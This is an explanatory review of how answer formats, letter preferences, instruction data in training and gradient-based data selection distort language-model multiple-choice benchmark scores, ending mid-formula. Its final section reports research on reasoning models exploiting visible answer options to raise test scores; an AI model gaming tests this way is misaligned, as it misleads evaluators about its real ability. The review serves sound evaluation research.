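Before fine-tuning, the model scored at chance on almost every benchmark when it had to answer with a letter, and three solved examples did not help. Examples can help a model use a format it has already learned, but they apparently can't teach symbol binding to a model this small. Fine-tuning more than doubled the letter score on ARC-Easy, which rose steadily with each checkpoint, while the other scoring methods gave flat or noisy curves. The skill did not transfer fully to questions with ten options, because all the training questions had four.

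Bunn and colleagues conclude that standard scoring underestimates a model's knowledge and that their method separates it from the ability to follow the format. The color results support this, because the untuned model could already copy the right color and only failed to give its letter. The separation is less clear on the other tests. Fine-tuning on SciQ alone gave a score of 58.3% on ARC-Easy, while fine-tuning on SWAG alone gave 35.3%. If the model had learned only the format from each dataset, and learned it equally well, the two scores should be close.

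The model scored 23 points higher on ARC-Easy after SciQ than after SWAG. SciQ may have taught it some science, or SWAG may have taught the format badly. The color task suggests that the second explanation matters a lot, because with four options the model scored 100% on colors after SciQ and 67% after SWAG. Let S = kb + (1 − kb)/4, where k is the share of questions the model can answer and b is the share of those answers it binds to the right letter. If the model can answer every color question (k = 1), a score of 67% means b = 0.56. If b is 1 after SciQ, the ARC-Easy score of 58.3% gives k = 0.44. With k = 0.44 and b = 0.56, the formula predicts about 44% on ARC-Easy after SWAG. Weak binding would then account for roughly 15 of the 23 points, and the rest could come from science content or from options that are harder to bind than colors. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the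 model binds science options as well as it binds colors.

Scores also kept rising as the team increased the number of SWAG questions from 10 to about 50,000. They would probably have levelled off much earlier if the model had needed to learn only the answer format. Either symbol binding takes many examples to learn, or the model was learning more than the format.

The cloze scores in this comparison are also lower than they could have been. Bunn and colleagues did not correct for length or use solved examples with cloze scoring. Gu and colleagues did both, and report 68.3% on ARC-Easy and 65.2% on HellaSwag for OLMo-1B, well above the scores after fine-tuning. The two teams may have used checkpoints with different amounts of training, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, they make it doubtful that fine-tuning small models before testing reveals more knowledge than careful cloze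 scoring does. A clearer advantage of fine-tuning is that it trains all models on the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use it this way to compare 56 base models. Erkan's soft-prompt tuning has the same aim but doesn't change the model's own weights.

### Tasks that suit one format better

PIQA, where cloze scoring beat fine-tuning by 11 points, is one of a group of tests that generally suit cloze scoring. *Models Know Models Best* compared the two formats across 22 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, without solved examples. The average scores differed widely, and on each test nearly all the models did better with the same format.

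| Test | Letter | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

In the last three tests, the model has to continue or complete a text. A HellaSwag-style question might describe a man who puts bread in a toaster and pushes the lever down, followed by four possible continuations: he takes out the toasted bread, waters the garden, starts driving or opens a textbook. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next words, so the cloze version is a familiar task. In the letter version, a list of options interrupts the text, and the model has to answer with a label instead.

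The same models scored 77.8% by letter on ARC-Challenge, so poor symbol binding in general can't explain these results. They seem able to link letters to options but not to treat an unfinished sentence as a question about a list. Solved examples help them do this. Gu and colleagues tested base models with five examples, and the stronger ones did about as well by letter as by cloze on HellaSwag.

People are bad at predicting which format suits a question. The researchers assigned formats to 200 questions per benchmark based on their grammar, such as cloze scoring for questions with a blank to fill, and trained a small classifier to apply the same rules. Compared with using the better single format for each benchmark, using the classifier's choices lowered the average score on eight of nine benchmarks, including by 17 points on OpenBookQA. A classifier trained on the models' own results did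 much better, adding about seven points on PIQA and WinoGrande. But its input included the position of the correct answer, so it could have learned to choose letter scoring whenever the correct answer had the letter a model tends to pick. The gain may therefore overstate how much ability the wrong format had hidden.

In comparisons of base and tuned models, the choice of test matters as much as the choice of format. If tuning raised a HellaSwag score with letter answers from 34% to 70%, the tuned model would only have reached the score typical of cloze scoring without any examples.

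### Preferences for particular letters

The preference for A that Alzahrani and colleagues found in Llama2-7B is not unusual. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) examined 20 models and found that most favored particular letters. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the options in their original order, 68.2% with every correct answer moved to A, and 41.2% with every correct answer moved to D.

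A preference for A could be a preference for the letter or for whatever comes first in the list. To separate the two, the team shuffled the option labels shown to GPT-3.5 so that A could appear next to any option, and the bias hardly changed. When they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, most of the bias disappeared, so the letters were the main cause in GPT-3.5. Some other models, including LLaMA-30B, still showed a clear preference for certain positions without the labels.

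Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured the preference for letters by giving five models a prompt with no question, in which every option was the word "choice". All five favoured A. The preference was most extreme in GPT-2, which scored 23.1% on MMLU but 0.7% on a version in which A was never correct, so it must have answered "A" almost every time. Llama 3 lost only about a percentage point on the same version.

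The favoured letter varies between models. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports models that avoid D rather than favour A. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, GPT-4o showed almost no preference, while Llama 3.3 leaned towards the second option and DeepSeek V3 chose the last one less often than the others.

Instruction tuning doesn't necessarily remove the preference, as the Falcon models in Zheng and colleagues' data show:

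| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B, base | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon-40B, tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |

The two models score almost the same on the ordinary test, but the base model favours C and the tuned model favours D even more strongly. Tuning would have seemed to add 21 points if all the correct answers had been at D, and to remove nine if they had all been at C. MMLU spreads its correct answers fairly evenly, so these biases don't distort the total much, but the spread may be less even in a small test or a single subject.

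In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) show that an uneven spread of letters can come from two different kinds of behaviour. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once at each letter. A model that sticks to one option then gives each letter once, and its answers to that question are perfectly even. Only questions on which the model changes its mind can make the total uneven, and this leads to an exact formula:

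unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. Both it and the unevenness on the left are standard deviations. In an invented example, one model changes its answer on 40% of four-option questions and gives A for 40% of its answers to them. Another changes its answer on only 10% of questions but gives A for 85% of its answers to those. If the other letters share the rest equally, both models answer A 31% of the time overall, although the first is unsure more often and the second leans more strongly toward A when it is unsure.

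Across 41 base and tuned models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Answers changed mostly on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. Letter preferences therefore affect answers mainly when a model is unsure, and a model that becomes more accurate for any reason will also look less biased.

Correcting for a model's preference for certain letters does not necessarily make its score a more accurate measure of its knowledge. Zheng and colleagues propose dividing each letter's probability by an estimate of the model's bias toward that letter regardless of content. Ok and colleagues found that this mainly reduces the skew, and that almost as many answers still change when the options are reordered. Asking each question with the options in two opposite orders and combining the probabilities prevented about a third of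 these changes, but in some cases the model then gave the same wrong answer every time.

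## How benchmark-style answers enter the training data

A language model learns to answer with only a letter, or with a number after a fixed marker, by training on text that contains questions answered in these formats. Some of this text comes from ordinary web pages, but developers deliberately add much more before and during instruction tuning.

### Older datasets rewritten as instructions

Before instruction tuning existed, researchers had built many datasets for single tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) turned 62 of these datasets into instructions, using ten templates for each, and tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters on the result. The paper called the tuned model FLAN, a name that now also refers to the data.

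One FLAN example is a question from ARC, a set of school science questions, about which season the Northern Hemisphere has when it is tilted directly toward the Sun. The word "OPTIONS" and a list of fall, winter, spring and summer follow the question, and the model trains on the response "summer". Wei and colleagues added the list to counter surface form competition, in which different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. Examples like this teach a model to choose from a list and respond with only its choice, but they don't teach symbol binding, the linking of an option to its letter, because the response is the option's text.

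To test whether FLAN could handle new kinds of task, Wei and colleagues left all datasets of the tested kind out of its tuning data. For instance, before testing whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another, they tuned it without any such data. But every kind of classification task listed its answer options in the same format, so the model had practised that format even when the task was new.

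FLAN beat the untuned model on most tests posed as questions or instructions, but on only three of seven tests that mostly involve finishing a sentence or passage. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instructions being largely redundant when the task is the same as in pretraining. The pattern fits the idea that part of the gain on the other tests came from learning how to respond. When asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, for example, the untuned model instead continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

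A second family of datasets started from the instructions that benchmark makers had written for crowd workers. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) describes Natural Instructions, a collection of 61 tasks made this way. The instructions for Quoref, a reading comprehension test, became one task of writing questions and another of answering them. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to 1,616 tasks with help from 88 contributors. Each task has a definition, some correct and incorrect outputs with explanations, and up to 6,500 practice questions. One definition, quoted in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (2022), begins "In this task, you will be shown an incorrect English sentence." A single older dataset can appear many times. According to *LINGO* (2023), contributors made 12 tasks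 from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, including classification and writing deliberately wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on this collection, and it beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 ROUGE-L points on 119 English tasks absent from both the tuning data and its source datasets. ROUGE-L measures how much of a response's wording overlaps with a reference answer. If the reference is "Yes", a model that answers in a full sentence containing the word loses most of the credit. The smaller model had learned the collection's answer style from 757 other tasks, so some of its lead probably came from style. It had clearly learned to do many of the tasks too, since human judges found 77% of its responses at least as good as the reference.

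### Exam questions and worked solutions

The copy of MMLU on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes an extra training set made from the training questions of other multiple-choice tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took their 100,000 questions from this set. In MMLU's format, the question about the seasons would have its options labelled A to D, and the whole response would be "D". To learn from this example, a model has to link summer to its letter.

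For mathematics, they combined two public sets, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, into about 600,000 examples. A solution written for GSM8K can end with the marker that the grader looks for. For the problem about the farmer's milk, it might read:

68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons  
200 − 24 = 176 gallons  
176 × $3.50 = $616  
#### 616

The first three lines give the model practice at arithmetic, and the last shows it where to put the answer. Training on many such solutions can improve both skills, but a higher GSM8K score alone won't show how much each contributed.

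### Questions and answers written by other models

Developers increasingly use language models to write benchmark-style training data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to rewrite posts and comments from academic Reddit forums as multiple-choice questions. The final midtraining data contain about 101 million of these documents. To test the questions, the team trained one copy of a model on 10 billion tokens of web text and another with half of that text replaced by the questions.

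| Test | Web text only | Half Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| ARC | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| Questions with written answers | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| GSM8K | 22.4 | 21.2 |

The scores rose on the two multiple-choice tests and fell slightly on the other two. Practice with the format would produce this pattern, whereas new knowledge should also have raised scores on written answers. But several tests in the third row supply a passage that contains the answer, so facts learned from Reddit might not have helped there.

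Stronger models also supply worked reasoning. In one part of the Olmo 3 data, a program generated problems, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote out their reasoning, and another program kept only the solutions with correct answers. This check is meant to remove mistakes, but it would presumably also reject correct answers that the program can't parse, so the surviving responses are likely to be more uniform in format than the stronger models' usual writing.

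The team also generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a harder math benchmark than GSM8K. A model trained on the new problems can learn a lot about what MATH questions look like without seeing any from the test set.

### Instructions in pretraining

In late 2023, technical reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo as documented cases. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering.

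OLMo-7B-0424, earlier called Olmo 1.7, is the base model whose letter score on MMLU began to rise after about 400 billion training tokens. Its developers had not instruction-tuned it, but its pretraining data contained instructions, so the rise doesn't show that a model can learn to answer with letters from ordinary web text alone.

Later Olmo models continued the practice. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN data in the midtraining corpus of OLMo 2. Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining mix has less FLAN data, at 5 billion tokens, but adds 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3, a set made for instruction tuning. Another 13.9 billion tokens are generated questions and answers, and about 8.3 billion are reasoning data. These four sources together make up more than a quarter of the mix.

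Ettinger and colleagues compared an earlier version of this mix with one that had the same number of tokens but no instruction or reasoning data. Including those data raised the average score from 63.6 to 64.9 on science and mathematics multiple-choice tests, from 66.7 to 68.1 on questions with written answers, and from 43.1 to 48.7 on mathematics problems. The multiple-choice gain was no larger than the others, so these data did more than teach the model to answer with a letter. The model may also have had little left to learn about answering with a letter, because the remaining sources could have included multiple-choice questions.

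In another trial, the details of the format greatly affected the score. Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on the Tülu 3 instructions with the special markers of a chat template included, and the model began to print those markers in its answers. It scored 0% on GSM8K, compared with 49.4% for a model trained on the same instructions without the template. When ordinary text replaced the markers, the score was 46.0%. They attribute the 0% score mainly to the grader's failure to find the answers, and removed the template from the midtraining data.

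The team also had to remove leaked test questions, many of which came from FLAN. FLAN consists of benchmark data put into templates, and some of that data came from the parts of benchmarks that developers use for testing. Removing the leaks lowered the score on DROP, a reading comprehension test. But the team had also removed over 60,000 of DROP's training examples, so the drop could reflect less practice with the task as well as less memorization of test questions.

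The GSM8K result was more surprising, because the data contained a complete leak of GSM8K, yet the model scored higher when the team removed it. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing, and Ettinger and colleagues repeat their explanation that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. If that is right, practice in the wrong format lowered the score more than the leaked answers raised it. The comparison did not vary the format alone, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

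### Keeping the data that raises scores

Developers can also introduce a test's format into the training data indirectly, by trying out candidate data and keeping whatever raises benchmark scores. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used extensive trials of this kind to choose their pretraining mixtures.

For mathematics alone, the Olmo 3 team did about 80 short training runs like the one with the Reddit questions, on 25 sources. One source they kept was a dataset that the OLMo 2 team had made to improve general mathematical ability, which it measured by GSM8K scores. In a trial, the dataset added 38.2 points on GSM8K and 10.4 on MATH. The gain on GSM8K may be larger because the dataset resembles GSM8K more closely in content and format, but MATH problems are also harder, so the same improvement in ability could add fewer points there.

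Choosing training data by benchmark score can favour data that teaches the answer format, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a model's score is S = kb + (1 − kb)/4, where k stands for knowledge and b for symbol binding, and the model has k = 0.60 and b = 0.50. One candidate dataset raises b to 0.60, which adds 4.5 points to the score. Another raises k to 0.70, which adds 3.75 points. A developer who looks only at the score will keep the first dataset, although it taught the model nothing about the subject. If b is already 0.95, the same rise in k adds 7.1 points, and better binding can add little. Selection by score should therefore favour format most strongly in models that haven't learned it yet.

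Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, measured how the type of exercise affects a model when the subject hardly changes. They had GPT-5-mini turn papers on motor control into eight types of exercise, including multiple choice, definitions and critiques of methods, and fine-tuned models on many mixtures of them. On Qwen3-32B, replacing an average type with critiques lowered accuracy by 9.7 points on questions that combine several facts. A model trained on an equal mixture of all the other types scored 22% on those questions, while one trained on a mixture chosen using the measured effects scored 34%. A program marked written answers by their similarity to a reference, so the gain could come from better reasoning or from a closer match to the expected style of answer.

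### LESS and selection by gradient

Testing every dataset with its own training run is expensive. A cheaper method is to estimate in advance which examples would help. LESS does this with gradients. An example's gradient is a long list of numbers that shows how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its loss, which is low when the model finds the correct response probable. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one should also lower the loss on the other. For one small step of simple training on example z, the loss on a target example z′ changes by approximately

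change in loss(z′) ≈ −(step size) × (gradient of z · gradient of z′)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, applied this idea to a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples, including FLAN data and human-written conversations. They first tuned a model briefly on a random 5% of the pool. They then computed a compressed gradient for each pool example, adjusted for the training algorithm, and one for each of a few examples of the target test. For MMLU, these were five questions from each of the 57 subjects. LESS compares the gradients by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike the formula's raw product, the cosine doesn't favor short responses just because their gradients are larger. LESS then scores each example by its best match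 to any one subject and keeps the top 5%.

Training on the selected 5% often gave better results than training on the whole pool. Xia and colleagues say the method "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples of the reasoning skills a target needs.

There is a simple reason why it might find format instead. For a question whose answer is B, the loss is −ln P(B), which splits exactly into two parts:

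−ln P(B) = −ln P(any of the four letters) − ln P(B, given one of the four letters)

As an invented example, suppose a model puts 20% of its probability on the four answer letters together and 8% on B, the correct one. The loss is 2.53, of which 1.61 comes from the low total probability on the letters and 0.92 from how that probability is divided among them. The model could remove almost two thirds of its loss by learning to respond with a letter, even if the relative probabilities of the four letters stayed the same. Some of the remaining loss may come from weak symbol binding. Training examples that teach these habits would lower the loss on MMLU whatever their subject, so a method that selects examples for lowering loss would tend to select them. The brief tuning at the start of LESS would probably reduce the part of the loss that comes from not responding with a letter.

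### What makes two gradients similar

Most benchmarks can't show whether gradients reflect format or subject matter, because tests of factual knowledge also tend to be multiple-choice. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung et al., 2026) separated the two by rewriting the same questions in different formats.

They used five benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and CRUXEval (predicting what a program outputs). They wrote each in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

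| Class | Answer formats |
|---|---|
| Judging a statement | True/False; Yes/No |
| Choosing one of four options | A–D; 1–4; W–Z; a–d |
| Structured text | JSON, a format that programs can read |

This gave 35 datasets. The team took 64 examples from each and computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone for each example. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosines between the gradients over all pairs of examples, one from each dataset. They left out the parameters that represent individual tokens so that two datasets wouldn't look similar just because they shared words.

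Gradients from single examples are noisy, which pulls these averages towards zero. To correct for this, the team divided each average by a measure of how well each dataset's examples agree among themselves:

corrected cosine = average cosine between A and B / √(average cosine within A × average cosine within B)

As a hypothetical example, if the averages are 0.25 within A, 0.16 within B and 0.08 between them, the corrected value is 0.08/0.20 = 0.40.

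The corrected cosine between gradients was about 0.4 for different benchmarks that shared an answer format, and near 0 for the same benchmark in formats from different classes. Pairs that shared neither a benchmark nor a class of format averaged −0.001, with a maximum of 0.03 across 280 pairs. A school mathematics problem and a science question thus gave similar gradients if both asked for a letter, but the same mathematics problem gave unrelated gradients when posed as a four-option question and as a true-or-false question.

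The result held on average across eight models from four families, ranging from 1 to 13 billion parameters. From the earliest pretraining checkpoints through to the tuned models, format predicted gradient similarity better than the benchmark did. Gradients were also similar for different labels within a class, such as A–D and 1–4, so the similarity probably reflects the act of choosing a labelled option rather than the letters themselves.

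The experiment gives subject matter little chance to affect the gradient, because the answer is only a label in six of the seven formats and the GSM8K answers contain no working. The gradient of a full worked solution might depend much more on its content. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only five English benchmarks, that JSON was the only structured format, and that they chose the classes themselves.

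They also examined the examples that LESS had selected, which Xia and colleagues had released. They sorted the examples by answer format with a simple program, whose labels matched human labels on 27 of the 30 examples checked by hand. The pool LESS selected from contained no data from any of the three target tests, yet each target's answer format was more common in the selection than in the pool. When the target was MMLU, letter answers were 3.7 times as common. Written-out reasoning was 2.4 times as common for BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for TyDiQA, a multilingual reading test.

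Letter answers were still only about 3.3% of the examples LESS selected for MMLU, or roughly 450 of 13,533. That is 3.7 times their 0.9% share of the pool. The shift away from long responses was much larger. They made up about 68% of the pool but only around 14% of the selection, or 0.2 times their pool share.

The selections alone don't prove that LESS responds to format, because multiple-choice questions in the pool may also be closer to MMLU in subject. The gradient experiment varied subject and format separately, and its results make format the more likely explanation.

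Kim and colleagues note that data in the same format as a test often improves results on it, so LESS may still raise scores. They dispute only the view that similar gradients indicate similar skills. A developer who used LESS and got a higher MMLU score could reasonably believe that the selected data taught the model something about MMLU's subjects, even if the gain came from the format. For future work, Kim and colleagues suggest putting a whole data pool into one answer format, then testing whether selection depends more on content and whether the tuning works better.

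## Tests that remove the instruction, change the labels or withhold the options

Researchers can test what tuning taught a model by removing something the model may have relied on and checking whether the gain in its score remains. They have removed the meaning of the training instructions, the usual labels on the options, and the options themselves.

### Instructions without their meaning

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the definitions and examples of 756 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks and tested it on 119 others.

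One experiment removed everything from the task definitions except the allowed answers. For example, one task shows a short story with two possible middle sentences and asks for the number of the sentence that makes the story implausible. Its definition became "Label: 1. Label: 2." Writing tasks have no fixed list of answers, so their definitions were removed entirely. On both kinds of task, a model tuned and tested with the stripped definitions scored almost the same as one that had the full definitions.

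In another experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but trained the model with a wrong example in each prompt. The example's answer had the right form but didn't fit its input. This made almost no difference when the model had up to 50 training questions per task. With 200 per task, correct examples gave slightly better results.

So most of the gain from tuning didn't depend on the part of the prompt that Kung and Peng removed or corrupted. But neither experiment tested a model that had no way of knowing what the task was. The prompts with stripped definitions still contained two correct examples, from which a model could work out the task, and the prompts with a wrong example still contained the full definition.

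Examples in the test prompt did affect the tuned models' answers. When Kung and Peng included a wrong example, scores fell for every model they compared, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle".

The same pattern held for LLaMA-7B, the largest model they tried. On tasks with a fixed list of answers, tuning with full definitions raised its score from 4.4% to 59.2%, and tuning with stripped definitions raised it to 56.6%. They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that other researchers had tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Stripping the definitions from the test prompts lowered Alpaca's score by about three points on tasks with a fixed list of answers, but by almost ten ROUGE-L points on writing tasks. Alpaca evidently used the definitions when it had to write more than a label.

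One explanation for these results is that the base model can already interpret many instructions, so tuning only has to make it respond to them. Hewitt (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that models trained only on responses, without instructions, still learned to follow instructions. Models trained on a narrow kind of instruction, such as requests for poems, also learned to follow unrelated ones, such as requests for recipes. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites an earlier finding that tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic words, while the knowledge in a response comes from the base model.

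If this is right, a model tuned on stripped definitions could still understand instructions. Kung and Peng's experiments show that the meaning of the tuning instructions added little to the scores, but the experiments can't show what the model understood before tuning. Kung and Peng acknowledge this limit, and that they tested no models above 7 billion parameters and none tuned by RLHF.

### Guessing among the allowed labels

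To find out where the gain came from, Kung and Peng compared the tuned T5 model with random guessing among each task's allowed labels. Guessing scored 42.6%, since many of the tasks have only a few labels. Untuned T5 scored only 12.78% because just 27% of its answers were allowed labels. After the model was tuned on a single question from each task, 97% of its answers were allowed labels and it scored 43%, about the same as guessing.

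Dividing each score by the share of valid answers gives the approximate accuracy of those answers. The table includes T0, an earlier model that other researchers tuned on 39 tasks.

| System | Valid answers | Score | Score ÷ valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untuned | 27% | 12.8% | 47% |
| T5, 1 training question per task | 97% | 43.0% | 44% |
| T5, 10 training questions per task | 96% | 44.3% | 46% |
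| T0 | 65% | 34.0% | 53% |
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.6% | 43% |

T5's score more than tripled, but the accuracy of its valid answers did not improve. This doesn't prove that tuning taught the model only to give valid answers. The untuned model may have given valid answers mostly on tasks with two labels, where a random guess is right half the time, while the tuned model may have given them on harder tasks too.

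A model that scores the same as guessing also isn't necessarily guessing. It could be good at some tasks and systematically wrong on others, which only a task-by-task comparison would show. With 200 training questions per task, the tuned T5 scored 52%, about nine points above guessing, and the tuned LLaMA-7B was even further above it. Learning the labels therefore explains nearly all of the gain when there are very few training questions, but not when there are more.

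Kung and Peng then prevented invalid answers with constrained decoding. As the model writes, a program blocks every token that would not continue one of the allowed labels, so if the labels are "Yes" and "No", the model has to write one of them. This raised T0's score from 34.03% to 51.31%. The score of the T5 model tuned on ten questions per task, which already gave mostly valid answers, rose only from 44.29% to 47.12%. Constrained decoding therefore moved T0 from below both T5 and random guessing to above both.

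Most of T0's 17-point rise could come from lucky guesses rather than from knowledge it had but couldn't express, because constrained decoding gives credit for both. About 35% of T0's answers were invalid, and replacing those with random labels would have added around 15 points, assuming the invalid answers were spread evenly over the tasks. T0's final score was almost nine points above guessing, which is better evidence that T0 had some relevant knowledge.

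A similar problem affects scores that give credit for partly correct answers. In one task, a model must label what a number in a text refers to, and the right answer is nearly always "REFERENCE" followed by a word from the text. The full definition repeats the word "reference" eight times. The model tuned on it gave the "REFERENCE" label for 55% of the questions, compared with 4% for the model tuned on the stripped version. Neither model got any of these answers fully right, but the first scored 33.8 points higher on ROUGE-L, probably because it had picked up a frequent word, not because it understood the task better.

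### The same questions with other labels

The labels on the options can be changed without changing the question. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* tested 20 tuned models on MMLU with different labels, and their average score was 63% with numbers, 42% with letters and 33% with Roman numerals. No model scored below chance with numbers, but five did with letters and ten did with Roman numerals.

| Tuned model | A, B, C, D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | I, II, III, IV |
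|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 13.1% | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.9% | 79.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 47.5% | 80.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 71.6% |

Llama-3.1 70B scored 72 points lower when the answer options were labeled with Roman numerals instead of numbers, so size alone doesn't make a model robust. Only exact matches counted, so a model that wrote "A. Bladder" instead of "A" got no credit.

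Most of the lost points seem to come from invalid answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the models gave a valid label 99% of the time with numbers, 51% with letters and 44% with Roman numerals. Many models answered with a number whatever the prompt asked for. If numbers also counted as valid in the other two conditions, 13 of the 20 models, instead of seven, would have had valid-answer rates above 80%. A model that writes "2" instead of "B" has probably chosen the second option but labeled it wrongly.

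Scoring only the valid answers doesn't help much. When Llama-3.1 70B had to answer MMLU-Pro questions with a letter, it gave a valid one 32% of the time, and about 79% of those were right. When it had to answer with a number, all its answers were valid and 53% were right. It seems to have given valid letters mainly on questions that were easy for it, so the 79% greatly overstates its accuracy across all the questions.

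The researchers also deleted the text of the options and left only the labels, so knowledge could not help and any valid answer had a one-in-four chance of being right on MMLU. The models averaged 23% with numbers, 14% with letters and 13% with Roman numerals. They rarely refused to choose between the blank options when the labels were numbers, although refusing could have been reasonable. The low scores with letters and Roman numerals are therefore mostly due to failures to answer in the required form.

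Removing the instruction that specified which labels to use from the test prompt had a similar effect. OLMo-2 32B lost 36 points on MMLU when the options were labelled with letters, but less than one point when they were labelled with numbers. The questions and options were the same, so the instruction must have mainly helped the model format its answers.

The paper compared five tuned models with their base models on MMLU-Pro. The table shows how many points tuning added for three of the pairs when the prompt contained no solved examples.

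| Model | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | +13.9 | +1.0 | +30.3 |
| Mistral 7B | +8.0 | −0.1 | +6.8 |
| Llama 8B | +4.6 | +8.1 | +2.0 |

Tuning raised Qwen 14B's score by 14 points when the answers were labelled with letters, but by only one point when they were labelled with numbers. New knowledge should have helped with all three sets of labels, so most of the 14-point gain probably came from the form of the answers. Numbers aren't a neutral measure for every model, though. Llama 8B gained most with numbers, but when the prompts contained three solved examples, tuning lowered its score with numbers by nine points and raised its score with letters by 14.

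These figures may also exaggerate how much labels matter for current models. The researchers compressed all the models to fit on a single graphics card and tested the 70-billion-parameter ones on only 5% of the questions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three newer models on legal questions with Ukrainian answer options. Changing the labels, including from Latin to Cyrillic letters, moved their scores by at most 2.7 percentage points.

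A gain that survives a change of labels is good evidence that the model learned more than those labels, but a gain that disappears is harder to interpret. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared 12 tasks in four equivalent answer formats. They report that a skill that raises scores by more than 40 points in the format used for training can have almost no effect on scores in the others, and conclude that models store capability relative to that format. The same result might also occur if a model has the skill but can't show it in an unfamiliar format.

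### Changes in the rankings

Changing the format affects some models more than others, so it can change how they rank. Alzahrani and colleagues ranked 11 models on MMLU and found that small changes could move a model by up to eight places. In one test, they replaced the answer letters with rare symbols such as "œ" and "§". Every model's score fell, but some fell much more than others. Yi-6b dropped from third to seventh or eighth with rare symbols or cloze scoring, while Mistral-7b and Llama2-7b, which are about the same size, never moved by more than two places. Smaller changes to the prompt, such as writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly affected the ranking.

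Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that Yi-6b may have overfitted to the style of the benchmark, but they could not check this because its training data aren't public. Extensive practice with lettered questions would explain why it did badly with rare symbols. When the team kept the letters and shuffled the options on three MMLU subjects, Yi-6b fell from third to ninth, while Llama2-13b-chat rose from ninth to fifth. Practice explains Yi-6b's fall less easily, because a model that had only practised the format should score about as well with the options in a new order. The fall could also be due to memorised questions, a preference for certain letters, or chance, since the test covered only three subjects.

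*ABCD* (2026) gave every option the same label, such as a dash, instead of a different letter, so that only the option's text could identify the model's choice. Which label was used still made some difference. The researchers suspect that "X" introduces a bias because people often use it to mark wrong answers, and they recommend labels with as little meaning as possible.

### Reasoning with and without the options

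Multiple-choice tests can also help a model by showing it the right answer among a few wrong ones. For example, a question might ask which positive number x satisfies x² + x = 182, with the options A. 11, B. 12, C. 13 and D. 14. A model that can't solve the equation can still try each option and find that 13² + 13 = 182. It then has to answer "C", which requires symbol binding. That skill is separate from trying out the options, so a model could find the right number but write "13" instead of "C", or reliably answer with letters but not work backwards from the options.

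In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured how much models gain from seeing the answer options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. Some of the models were reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

One study had the model answer each question twice, once with the options shown before it reasoned and once without ever seeing them, and compared the two answers. The study first removed questions that make no sense without options, such as those containing "which of the following", leaving 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. For GSM8K and MATH, it used multiple-choice versions whose wrong options are mistakes that other models had made.

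Some of the difference between the two scores is luck, because a model that sees the options can guess. The team's measure of exploitation removes this part. If F is the share of questions a model gets right without options, M is its score with options, and n is the number of options, then

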